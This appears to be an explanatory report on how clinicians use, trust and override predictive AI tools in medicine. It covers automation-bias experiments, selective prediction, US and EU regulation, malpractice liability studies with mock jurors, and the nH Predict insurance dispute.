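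*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of rare genetic syndromes, found weak evidence that explanations helped participants tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Participants diagnosed patients from their faces, first alone and then with the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, their confidence fell by an average of 0.154 with explanations and 0.056 without. When it was right, their confidence rose by 0.409 with explanations and 0.296 without. However, the margins of error were large, and wrong predictions could still mislead participants.

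Explanations might also persuade clinicians to follow good advice that they would otherwise ignore. Hildt describes a randomised trial in Copenhagen in which software listened to emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests without giving reasons. The software recognised more arrests than dispatchers did, but dispatchers who received its alerts identified no more than those who worked without it. Other researchers have suggested that reasons would have made the dispatchers more willing to act. Nobody has tested this, and the software's many false alarms are another plausible cause. Even if reasons did make dispatchers act on more alerts, that would not show that reasons help them tell which alerts to act on.

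### When the tool withholds its answer

A tool can mark a doubtful prediction as uncertain, but clinicians may ignore the warning, as happened with the less experienced pathologists who read the larynx slides. A stronger measure is selective prediction, in which the tool withholds predictions likely to do harm and leaves the clinician to decide alone.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states, again using cases of respiratory failure. This time the participants also chose whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. A patient could need any combination of the three, or none.

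Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. In three of those six cases, at least one of the AI's predictions was wrong. The software showed every prediction to 125 randomly chosen clinicians. For the other 134, it withheld the wrong predictions and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". Before starting, this group had to confirm that the message implied nothing about whether the patient had the disease.

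The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. They withheld every wrong prediction, along with some correct ones, which made up about 11% of those withheld. The figures below cover only the predictions selected this way. In practice, a tool would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, probably from its own uncertainty.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
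|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions removed almost all of the extra overtreatment, but clinicians still missed 42% of needed treatments, compared with 31% when they had no AI. They missed about as many when they saw the wrong predictions, so selective prediction had little effect on the number of treatments missed because of a faulty tool.

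Seeing no prediction for a disease seems to have influenced the clinicians. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some took this to mean the disease was absent, despite the instructions. Others may have concentrated on the diseases that had a visible prediction. In respiratory failure, they point out, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unnecessary one, so the remaining errors may be the more harmful kind.

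The study's design limits these conclusions. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the later decline. The team compared each AI condition with working alone, not with the other AI condition, which leaves some doubt about the improvement from 50% to 55%. Selective prediction also relied on perfect knowledge of which predictions were wrong, an advantage that no real tool would have.

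Experience with decision-support software may help. Among the 78 clinicians who had used it before, accuracy fell by nine points when they saw the wrong predictions and recovered completely when the software withheld them. Among the 181 who had not, accuracy fell by 12 points and recovered by only three. However, the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians, and the team did not test these differences statistically.

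### Recording a judgement before seeing the prediction

A hospital can change when clinicians see the tool's output instead of changing the output itself. A doctor who must enter her own estimate first can then compare it with the prediction.

In the earlier example, a clinician is right in 80% of yes-or-no decisions and a tool in 90%, with independent errors. They disagree in 26 of 100 cases, which include eight of the tool's ten errors. If the clinician records her own answers before seeing the tool's predictions, she knows which 26 cases deserve a second look, though she still needs a further test or a colleague to settle them. If she sees the prediction first and adopts it, she discovers none of these disagreements. The benefit of recording her answers first would be smaller in practice because clinicians and tools often make errors on the same difficult patients.

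Experiments do not show that answering before seeing advice makes people weigh it well. The German dermatologists and the GPs who assessed possible bowel cancer all answered first. The dermatologists mostly kept their own answers, right or wrong, while the GPs moved their answers about halfway towards the algorithm's. Neither study had a group that saw the advice from the start.

The blood clot study did have such a group. For the 85-year-old patient, only the clinicians who had already chosen a treatment reacted strongly to her risk of bleeding. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that committing to an answer first does not always make people stick to it, and may make an unexpected number more surprising.

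A hospital could also compare doctors' own recorded estimates with what later happened to their patients, to find out whether the doctors' unaided skill was declining.

### Error rates and practice on planted errors

Knowing a tool's overall error rate does not help a doctor decide which predictions to reject. If the tool is right more often than she is, the figure simply tells her to follow it always. Error rates for different kinds of patient are more useful. Suppose the tool is right for 95% of most patients but for only 70% of those with kidney disease, who make up a fifth of the total. Its overall accuracy is therefore 90%. A doctor who is right 80% of the time in both groups should follow the tool for most patients and her own judgement for those with kidney disease:

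0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%

The calculation requires a doctor to know her own accuracy as well as the tool's, and few do. The dermatologists knew how accurate their AI was, but presumably did not know that they were right less often than it was. The GPs who read about an algorithm's origin and accuracy weighted its advice about as heavily as those who did not.

Trainers could also let clinicians practise on cases in which the tool makes planted errors. The pilot with nurses and physicians was similar in that participants learned after each case whether the recommendation had been wrong, yet they still accepted half of the wrong ones. They might have accepted more without this feedback, but the pilot had no comparison group that went without it. It also did not test participants afterwards on a different tool.

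Practice of this kind could also make clinicians too distrustful. Someone who trains on a tool that is wrong half the time may learn to distrust one that is wrong a tenth of the time. Trainers would need to plant enough errors for clinicians to learn from, then tell them how much rarer errors are in the real tool.

### The FDA's test of independent review

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as a medical device, but Congress exempted much decision support in 2016. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, sets out the four conditions for exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or certain other signals. It must work with medical information about the patient or with sources such as guidelines. It must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.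 The professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions on 6 January 2026, without seeking public comment. The agency's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI, although the guidance never mentions AI specifically (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*).

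Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software had to offer more than one recommendation to be exempt from the device rules. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA now intends not to enforce those rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This makes it easier to sell tools that recommend one course of action. Risk scores also no longer automatically count against a product. The FDA's examples include software that estimates the risk of a cardiovascular event from test results, lifestyle and demographics.

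Software remains a medical device if it calls for immediate action, for example within 24 hours, or if it predicts how a patient will respond to treatment. Developers may therefore find it easier to sell a tool that shows only a patient's untreated risk than one that estimates the benefit of treatment, although the benefit matters more for the decision.

The FDA justifies the review condition partly by the danger of automation bias. Cooley objects that the agency's only citation for that danger is a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute, but there is now medical evidence, including the experiments with false advice about mammograms and written cases. There is also some support for excluding urgent recommendations, since pathology experts under time pressure moved closer to an AI's estimates, including wrong ones.

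The evidence that independent review protects patients is much weaker. In the 2023 Michigan study, clinicians could see that a model had relied on the wrong part of an X-ray, but this barely helped them. Because that model analysed X-rays, however, it would have failed the first condition and counted as a device anyway. A clinician can check a risk score built from a few familiar facts more easily than a heatmap. The study gives regulators reason to doubt that access to a tool's reasoning is enough, but it does not show that review fails for the simpler tools the exemption covers.

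### The repeal of model cards in US health records

A separate set of American rules covers software in electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies record systems, and its earlier HTI-1 rule required developers to describe the predictive tools in them. These descriptions, known as "model cards", covered matters such as how the developers had designed and tested a tool. MLO's *HHS finalizes rule to advance health IT interoperability and algorithm transparency* describes the rule's purpose as giving clinicians a consistent baseline of information about the algorithms they use. Certified systems support care at more than 96% of US hospitals.

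In October 2026, ONC published its HTI-5 rule, which removes the duties to provide this information and to manage the risks of predictive tools. According to the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, the change takes effect on 28 December 2026. Developers may still have to provide this information under FDA rules, anti-discrimination law or their contracts with hospitals.

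ONC based the repeal partly on developers' reports of little engagement by clinical users. When it proposed the change, it also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The experiments are consistent with that view for decisions at the bedside. A doctor seeing a patient is unlikely to read a technical description of a model, and general facts about the model would seldom reveal that a particular prediction was wrong.

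People other than bedside clinicians could also read the disclosures. A buyer who knew that the algorithm Obermeyer and colleagues audited predicted spending instead of illness could have questioned that choice before using the algorithm. To check a tool for bias, hospitals also need to know how developers built and tested it. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirements.

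Hospitals will now have to negotiate for the information. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises them to review their licence agreements, because many capabilities will depend on contracts instead of certification. A large hospital system can probably insist on seeing error rates for different patient groups, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and fewer staff to interpret those rates.

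### The EU AI Act

The European Union has kept its disclosure requirements but delayed them. Its AI Act places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI in medical devices that need independent assessment before sale. Much prognostic software that informs treatment falls into this category. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

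Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, the known circumstances that could create risks and, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of people. The doctor in the kidney disease example needed these group figures. They will help her only if the hospital presents them in a form she can use while deciding, such as a warning that appears for the patients concerned.

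Article 14, on human oversight, requires developers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output and decide not to use it. Developers must also enable those people to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Awareness alone may not achieve much. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had taken a course on AI, and planted errors still worsened their reasoning. The Act does not require developers to prove by experiment that the people overseeing a system catch its errors.

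Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them. The organisation that made the decision must explain the system's part in it and the main elements of the decision. However, the right applies only to the high-risk uses that the Act itself lists. These include the triage of emergency patients, but a cancer prognosis tool that is high-risk only because it is a medical device is not covered. A patient whose doctor withholds chemotherapy because of such a tool would therefore have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

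## Overriding a tool and the pressures against it

A clinician overrides a tool when she rejects its prediction or recommendation. She may have a good reason, such as knowing a fact that the tool lacks. American and European rules on medical software both rely on clinicians being free to act on such reasons, and the EU AI Act requires developers to make overrides possible. But even when the law allows an override, a jury may hold it against the clinician, or an insurer may refuse to pay for the care she chooses instead.

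### When an override is justified

The clearest case for overriding a tool is Paul Meehl's example of a professor who goes to the cinema most Fridays but has just broken his leg. The broken leg is certain, its effect is obvious, and it is so rare that the record of past Fridays contains nothing like it. In medicine, a tool that estimates survival after bowel cancer from the tumour's stage and the patient's age cannot account for the severe heart failure that the patient's doctor diagnosed last week.

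Most of what a clinician notices is less decisive than a broken leg. To work out how far a new fact should change a prediction, she can multiply the odds of the outcome by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × (how common the fact is among patients who have the outcome / how common it is among those who do not)

Suppose a tool estimates a patient's risk of dying within a year at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Her doctor sees that she can no longer get out of a chair without help. If this difficulty is three times as common among patients who die as among those who survive, the odds become 3 to 9 and the risk 25%. That should change the decision of a doctor whose treatment threshold is 20%, but not of one whose threshold is 40%.

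The ratio has to be measured among patients to whom the tool gives the same risk. The tool may already include age and recent hospital stays, which partly explain why immobile patients die sooner. A doctor who then adds the full effect of immobility counts some of that effect twice. Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians who are free to override predictions find too many exceptions and overturn more correct predictions than wrong ones.

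A patient may also fall outside the population that the developers studied. If their data included nobody over 85, the prediction for a woman of 93 is an extrapolation, which is a reason to give it less weight, though her doctor's own estimate may rest on only a handful of such patients. A tool developed elsewhere may still be suitable. The nausea model in Utrecht came from another hospital, but it improved once researchers adjusted it to local records.

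Sometimes a tool's input data are wrong. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, warns that software could base a plausible recommendation on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). A doctor who spots the error should disregard the output, but the AMA points out that she may have no way to check the data.

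A patient's wishes can justify rejecting a recommended treatment, but they have no bearing on whether the predicted risk is right.

### How often clinicians override, and how often they are right

The best-known override rates come from drug alerts. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) found that American clinicians overrode 52.6% of 157,483 alerts. They reviewed a sample of those overrides and judged about half appropriate. These alerts apply fixed rules about, for example, allergies and drug interactions. A doctor who dismisses a warning about a drug her patient has taken safely for years isn't disputing a forecast, so the figure is weak evidence of how often clinicians override prognostic tools.

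For tools that estimate something about the individual patient, two of the experiments on wrong advice allow a rough calculation. On a yes-or-no decision, an override either corrects a wrong output or spoils a right one. If p is the share of overrides in which the clinician was right, then:

final accuracy = tool's accuracy + share of cases overridden × (2p − 1)

Overrides raise accuracy only if p is more than one half.

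| | German dermatologists, skin lesions | Nurses and physicians, written cases |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 5,352 | 1,428 |
| Tool's accuracy | 79% | 48% |
| Cases overridden | 1,732 (32%) | 486 (34%) |
| Overrides that were right | 487 (28%) | 374 (77%) |
| Final accuracy | 65% | 66% |

The two groups overrode the tool about equally often, but the dermatologists' overrides reduced accuracy by 14 percentage points, while the other group's increased it by 18. Most of this difference comes from the tools' error rates. The dermatologists' tool was wrong 21% of the time and the other group's 52%, so random overrides would have been right 21% and 52% of the time. Both groups did better than that, so they had some ability to choose when to disagree. But the dermatologists disagreed far too often with a tool that was more accurate than they were.

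A hospital therefore can't tell from an override rate alone whether its doctors override too much. These figures are only a rough guide to how doctors use prognostic tools, since both experiments used written or photographed cases with a known answer, and the dermatology study counted undecided ratings as wrong.

With real patients, it is much harder to find out whether an override helped. If a doctor rejects a recommendation to stop treatment and the patient lives, nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang got around this problem in their study of American bail judges, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). They estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it and that the other 10% did better. Doctors have different training and information, but the result is a reason not to judge everyone's discretion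 by the average.

Studies of prognostic tools in daily care seldom count overrides. In the heart failure trial REVEAL-HF, clinicians openly disagreed with the predicted risk in at most about 7% of their responses. But a clinician who carries on as before may have agreed with the prediction, rejected it or forgotten it.

### Why intensive care doctors kept giving antibiotics

The INHALE trial examined clinicians' reasons more closely. It evaluated a rapid laboratory test in English intensive care units, for patients who seemed to have caught pneumonia in hospital. The test looks for microbial genes in lung fluid and gives results within hours, while an ordinary culture takes two or three days. An optional algorithm then suggested which antibiotic to use. The trial concerned diagnosis rather than prognosis, but it involved real patients and prescriptions.

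In *Machine says go, doctor says no*, Stewart, Enne and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians to complete a one-minute questionnaire within 24 hours of each prescribing decision, and compared the answers with their prescriptions. A decision counted as consistent with a positive result if the patient got a drug that works against the microbe, and with a negative result if the patient got no antimicrobial.

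| Test result | Decisions | Consistent with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Microbe found | 111 | 98 (88%) |
| Nothing found | 48 | 6 (13%) |
| All | 159 | 104 (65%) |

Much of the apparent agreement in these figures may come from a habit of prescribing, rather than from clinicians trusting positive results and distrusting negative ones. They gave an effective drug in 88% of the positive cases, but they also gave some drug in 42 of the 48 negative ones (88%). A doctor who gave every patient a broad-spectrum antibiotic without reading the result would appear to follow nearly all positive results and no negative ones.

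The prescribing algorithm is a better test of influence because it named particular drugs and favoured narrow-spectrum ones. Clinicians followed it in 36 of 111 cases (32%) but thought they had done so in 62 of the 104 cases where they answered the question (60%), so their own reports are unreliable.

One of the reasons Stewart and colleagues identified, a suspected infection outside the lungs, is close to a broken leg. When clinicians suspected such an infection, the odds that they acted in line with the test were about a fifth as high. The test examines only lung fluid, so a negative result is no reason to leave an infected wound untreated. Clinicians were more likely to follow the result when X-rays or blood tests also pointed to infection, and when the speed of the result had influenced them. Believing the result made no detectable difference once the analysis adjusted for whether it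 was positive.

Other reasons had more to do with the prescriber. Stewart and colleagues describe a strong urge to err on the side of caution, and unwritten rules that clinicians pick up from one another, for example through the story of a colleague who withheld antibiotics and "faced the consequences". An untreated infection can kill a patient within days and leave the doctor to explain why, whereas antibiotic resistance builds up over years and nobody traces it to one prescription.

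Some of the 42 decisions to treat after a negative test were surely right, because the test can miss infections. The analysis did not link decisions to patient outcomes, so it cannot show how many were right. It covered only the 61% of eligible decisions for which clinicians returned a questionnaire, and the Covid-19 pandemic began partway through the study.

### What mock jurors punish

In intensive care, fear of blame encouraged doctors to override a negative test. It can also discourage overrides, when the tool raises an alarm that the doctor thinks is false. *NEJM AI* published an experiment on this in 2025. As Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes it, more than 1,300 members of the public judged two invented lawsuits against a radiologist. In one the radiologist had missed a bleed in the brain, and in the other an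 abnormality in the chest that turned out to be lung cancer. The researchers varied what the jurors heard about AI. These are the results for the brain bleed:

| What jurors heard | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and this is how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |

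*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer, again more than when it had agreed with the radiologist. Both cases concern image reading, where the tool detects something already present rather than predicting what will happen.

Jurors were also more lenient when they knew the AI's error rate. The share who found against the radiologist fell from one half to a third, but this radiologist had agreed with the AI, so the drop does not show how much the information helps one who overrode it. For that case, Bettelheim reports only that fewer jurors found against the doctor when they knew the error rate.

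Error rates could matter a great deal to someone judging an override, because most alarms for a rare condition can be false even when the software is good. If 50 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the software detects 45 of the bleeds but wrongly flags a tenth of the other scans, 95 of its 140 alarms (68%) are false. A radiologist who dismisses an alarm after a careful look is often right. But patients don't sue over correctly dismissed alarms, so jurors see only the cases in which the radiologist was wrong.

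Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks jurors may assume that AI "gets everything perfect". A simpler explanation is that a radiologist who misses a bleed after a warning has ignored a reason to look again, which would seem worse whether the warning came from software or a colleague. None of the experiment's conditions included a warning from a colleague, so the results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

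Either way, radiologists have an incentive to agree with the AI. In the brain bleed case, radiologists who made an error were 23 points safer if the AI had made the same error than if they had overruled a correct AI. Grayson Baird, another member of the team, told Radiology Business, in *Medical malpractice and AI*, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." A doctor who is fairly sure that an alarm is false can protect herself by ordering another scan, but the patient bears the cost, delay and worry.

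The same team tested a remedy with 282 new participants and the brain bleed case. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* compared a radiologist who read the scan once, after seeing the AI's output, with one who read it first without the AI and then again with it. In both versions, the AI found the bleed and the radiologist missed it. Of the jurors who heard about a single reading, 106 of 142 (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) of those who heard about two. The experiment does not show whether the difference came from the second reading or from the radiologist having formed an opinion before seeing the AI's output. The lower figure is close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the first experiment, so reading twice may remove most of the added legal risk from disagreeing with the AI. The extra reading also takes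 up some of the time that hospitals buy such software to save.

### Judging a treatment decision

Two other experiments were about treatment, so they are closer to prognostic tools. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), American adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system that her hospital routinely used recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a much higher one (4,500 mg). Her doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

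Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 with new American participants, adding German adults and, by early 2024, German doctors. German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, so doctors' opinions matter there roughly as jurors' do in the United States. The table lists the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

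| Group judging | Dose given | AI had advised it | AI had advised the other dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,356 US adults, 2020 | Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| 1,202 US adults, 2023 | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German adults | Standard | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| | Nonstandard | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| 248 German doctors | Standard | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| | Nonstandard | 6.07 | 5.31 |

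(The published average for German doctors who judged the advised nonstandard dose is 60.07, which is impossible on a seven-point scale. The paper's other figures fit 6.07.)

In the 2020 experiment, participants rated a doctor 1.22 points lower if she went against the AI, whichever dose she gave, and a further 0.68 points lower if she gave the nonstandard dose. They therefore rated a doctor who rejected a nonstandard recommendation and gave the standard dose slightly below one who followed it. Legal scholars had expected the opposite, because malpractice law traditionally favours customary care.

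Tobia and colleagues predicted that the pressure to accept AI advice would grow as its use became more common. Among Americans it seems to have shrunk, since the penalty for going against the AI was 0.42 points in 2023, about a third of the earlier figure. The samples came from different survey panels and the researchers excluded a large share of each, so some of the fall may be an artefact. The German doctors judged everyone leniently, and their ratings for giving the standard dose on the AI's advice and against it differed by an amount small enough to be chance.

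A rating of reasonableness is different from a verdict, and in 2023 every version was rated above the midpoint of the scale. At trial, jurors hear experts from both sides and argue with one another before deciding. Few malpractice claims reach a jury verdict, but, as Tobia and colleagues point out, both sides consider what a jury would probably do when they settle.

### Who is responsible in law

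Courts have given doctors little guidance on how AI changes malpractice liability, and Bettelheim reports that experts know of few precedents. One decided case, a wrongful death claim in Alabama, involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The software developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors, which also left them free to override the tool.

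Medical Protection, a British organisation that defends clinicians, calls a doctor in this position a "liability sink". *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) summarises its argument that a patient may accuse a doctor of negligence if she rejects a tool's good advice, and that she is still the obvious person to sue if she follows its bad advice. English courts have held that software is not a "product" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, so a patient harmed by a standalone program may be unable to sue its maker under that Act. Phillips replies that negligence law is flexible enough for courts to consider who owed the patient a duty and who broke it, which may suit complicated cases better than automatically blaming the manufacturer.

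In November 2026, the AMA called for US laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be held responsible for harm from tools they make mandatory. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the policy also covers physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or who reject its recommendation.

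If lawmakers shielded only doctors who use a tool as intended from liability, the pressure against overriding it would grow because following it would become even safer for them. A doctor could ignore a sound warning without legal risk if the law shielded only those who reject the tool's advice. Shielding both groups would remove the bias, but it would also weaken one reason to check carefully, and an injured patient would then depend on being able to sue someone else. The AMA represents the doctors who would benefit, but its separate October 2026 framework for AI that performs clinical tasks is more even-handed. As Kallur describes in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, it would assign accountability based on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm.

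### nH Predict and the insurer's decision

A doctor can override a prediction about her patient and still be overruled if somebody else uses the same prediction to decide what to pay for. This is the central complaint in the dispute over nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The algorithm came from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, bought in 2020. The dispute concerns Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of public insurance for older Americans.

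In November 2023, the estates of two deceased members sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement and stopped paying for care the patients' own doctors considered necessary. They also allege that the tool has a 90% error rate.

The 90% is the share of appealed denials that members won, not the share of length-of-stay predictions that were wrong. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of members appeal. At those rates, of every 10,000 people refused care, 20 would appeal and 18 would win, and nobody would re-examine the other 9,980 decisions. The error rate among those is unknown, though probably lower, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

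Sources outside the lawsuit support some of the background. The health news site STAT reported in 2023, citing internal documents and former employees, that managers had set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. If that is accurate, employees were allowed to depart from the prediction but could hardly do so in practice. Patients with the same diagnosis recover at such different speeds that honest individual judgements would not stay so close to a forecast. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealth's insurance arm had denied 10.9% of requests for post-acute care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The algorithm did not necessarily cause the rise, because the company changed other parts of its review process in those years.

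UnitedHealth denies the central allegation. It says that nH Predict is a guide to the help a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions, and that the company bases those decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith to continue, partly because, according to the plan documents, clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The case could then proceed to evidence-gathering, but the judge had not decided whether the allegations were true.

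California responded to the wider concern with SB 1120, a law in force since January 2025. When an insurer uses AI to review whether care is medically necessary, the tool must take into account the patient's own history and circumstances and may not rely solely on group data. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The law covers health plans that the state regulates, and federal rules generally take precedence for Medicare Advantage, so it would probably not have helped the patients in the Minnesota case. Federal officials told Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024 that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending a patient's care.

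SB 1120 guarantees that a person signs the denial, but not that she reviews the case with an open mind. A reviewer with hundreds of files and a target to meet has a strong incentive to accept the tool's figure. American physicians already doubt the human reviews they encounter. In the American Medical Association's *AMA Survey* (2026) of 1,000 practising physicians, only 24% said that appropriately qualified clinicians consistently carried out insurers' reviews of medical necessity. Physicians reported handling an average of 40 requests for insurers' approval a week, which took them and their staff 13 hours. Every override that leads to an appeal adds to that time. The survey records the opinions of only one side in a long dispute between physicians and insurers.

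### The case against protecting discretion

The freedom to override a tool also protects doctors who practise badly. The dermatologists were wrong in 72% of their disagreements with the AI, and reviewers judged about half of paediatric cardiologists' departures from standard plans unjustified. Surgeons who keep doing an operation that proved useless in trials will call it clinical judgement, whether or not they have noticed something the trials left out.

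On this view, the mock jurors may have judged appropriately. In every version that carried a penalty for the radiologist, the AI was right and a patient suffered because the radiologist had dismissed its warning. A legal system that never penalised such decisions would give doctors less reason to heed accurate warnings.

Some critics would go further and take the doctor out of many decisions. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* quotes a 2026 JAMA article in which Vinod Khosla and his co-writers predict that AI will be ready for "maybe many" medical reasoning tasks by 2030. At least two of them, Khosla and the chief executive of the health company Curai, have a commercial interest in that conclusion, though this does not determine whether their argument is sound.

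But it assumes that clinicians cannot learn which of their overrides work. In both experiments in the table above, they chose when to override better than chance would. It also assumes that the tool's accuracy is known and stable, which was not true of the Epic Sepsis Model. And it does not apply to an override that respects a patient's informed refusal. A blanket rule for or against overriding treats a doctor who knows a decisive fact the tool lacks, such as a broken leg, the same as one who merely dislikes the tool.

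### Recording reasons and reviewing outcomes

A hospital can try to tell those two doctors apart by asking for a reason with each override and later checking how the patients fared. A short list would cover most cases:

- the tool lacks an important fact about the patient
- one of the facts it used is wrong or out of date
- the patient is unlike the people whose records the developers used
- the patient does not want the recommended treatment
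- the clinician disagrees with the threshold for treatment
- the clinician doubts the prediction but cannot say why

The first three reasons concern the prediction and can be checked against outcomes. Disagreement about a threshold is a matter of values, which the department should discuss openly rather than leave to each doctor. The last reason belongs on the list because people will otherwise pick one of the others.

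Suppose a tool gives 720 patients a 10% risk of dying within a year, and doctors judge that 120 of them are at higher risk. A year later, the hospital compares the deaths:

| Doctor's reason for raising the risk | Patients | Died within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Severe frailty, which the tool does not count | 60 | 18 (30%) |
| General impression | 60 | 6 (10%) |
| Risk not raised | 600 | 60 (10%) |

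In this invented example, the doctors who cited frailty used relevant information that the tool lacked, while general impressions added nothing. The developers should consider adding frailty to the tool, since an exception that occurs in one patient out of 12 is too common to count as a "broken leg". Even with 60 frail patients, the true death rate could plausibly be from 20% to 43%, so small hospitals would need to pool their records.

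The comparison fails if the doctors' judgement changed the treatment and the treatment changed the outcome, so reviewers need to record what treatment each patient received. They also need to look at some cases in which the doctor followed the tool, because reviewing only overrides would miss the mistakes doctors made by following it.

A resolution submitted to the AMA in April 2026 proposes that clinicians meet weekly, fortnightly or monthly to review the outcomes of all patients whose care involved AI recommendations, including delayed consequences of earlier treatment (American Medical Association, 2026). These reviews would catch errors shared by the clinician and the tool, but a busy department could soon have too many cases to discuss and would have to review a sample.

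Recording the reasons for a decision can also put pressure on doctors. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it takes two minutes of typing, tired doctors will accept more recommendations. The hospital could ask for a one-word reason in both cases and leave the detail for the review. It also has to decide who may read the reasons. Malpractice insurers want clinicians to write down why they agreed or disagreed with a tool, according to Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can’t get you out of a medical malpractice claim*. A clear note made at the time may help a doctor's defence, but it also gives a patient's lawyer proof that the doctor saw the warning and rejected it. Reviewers should check what doctors wrote against what they did, because the INHALE clinicians made mistakes when reporting their own prescribing.

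## What a prediction does to the patient's choice

A patient's refusal is a legitimate reason to override a tool, but she can refuse a treatment only if someone presents it as a choice. Before she meets her doctor, the tool's developers may have decided which outcome counts, over how many years, and how much benefit justifies treatment.

### Where values enter a tool

Choosing which outcome to predict is a value judgement. IBM's Watson for Oncology ranked cancer treatments for individual patients by disease-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer coming back. That measure counts a year with severe nerve damage the same as a year in good health. It also does not show whether a treatment lengthens life or only delays recurrence. In *Ethics of medical AI*, Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela (2020) point out that people disagree about whether disease-free survival should always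 be the goal of treatment. They argue that IBM made this contested goal the default by building it into Watson. They also worry that developers will choose outcomes because they are easy to measure.

Even "survival" can mean different things in different tools. *Redevelopment of the Predict* (Farmer, Pearson and colleagues, 2021) describes the redesign of Predict, a website that estimates survival after breast cancer surgery. It reports that some patients on internet forums preferred a rival tool, CancerMath, because its figures were more optimistic. They were more optimistic because CancerMath left out deaths from other causes. If 20 women in 100 die of breast cancer within ten years and 15 die of something else, CancerMath would show 80% survival and Predict 65%. Both figures are correct, but a frightened patient may react to them very differently.

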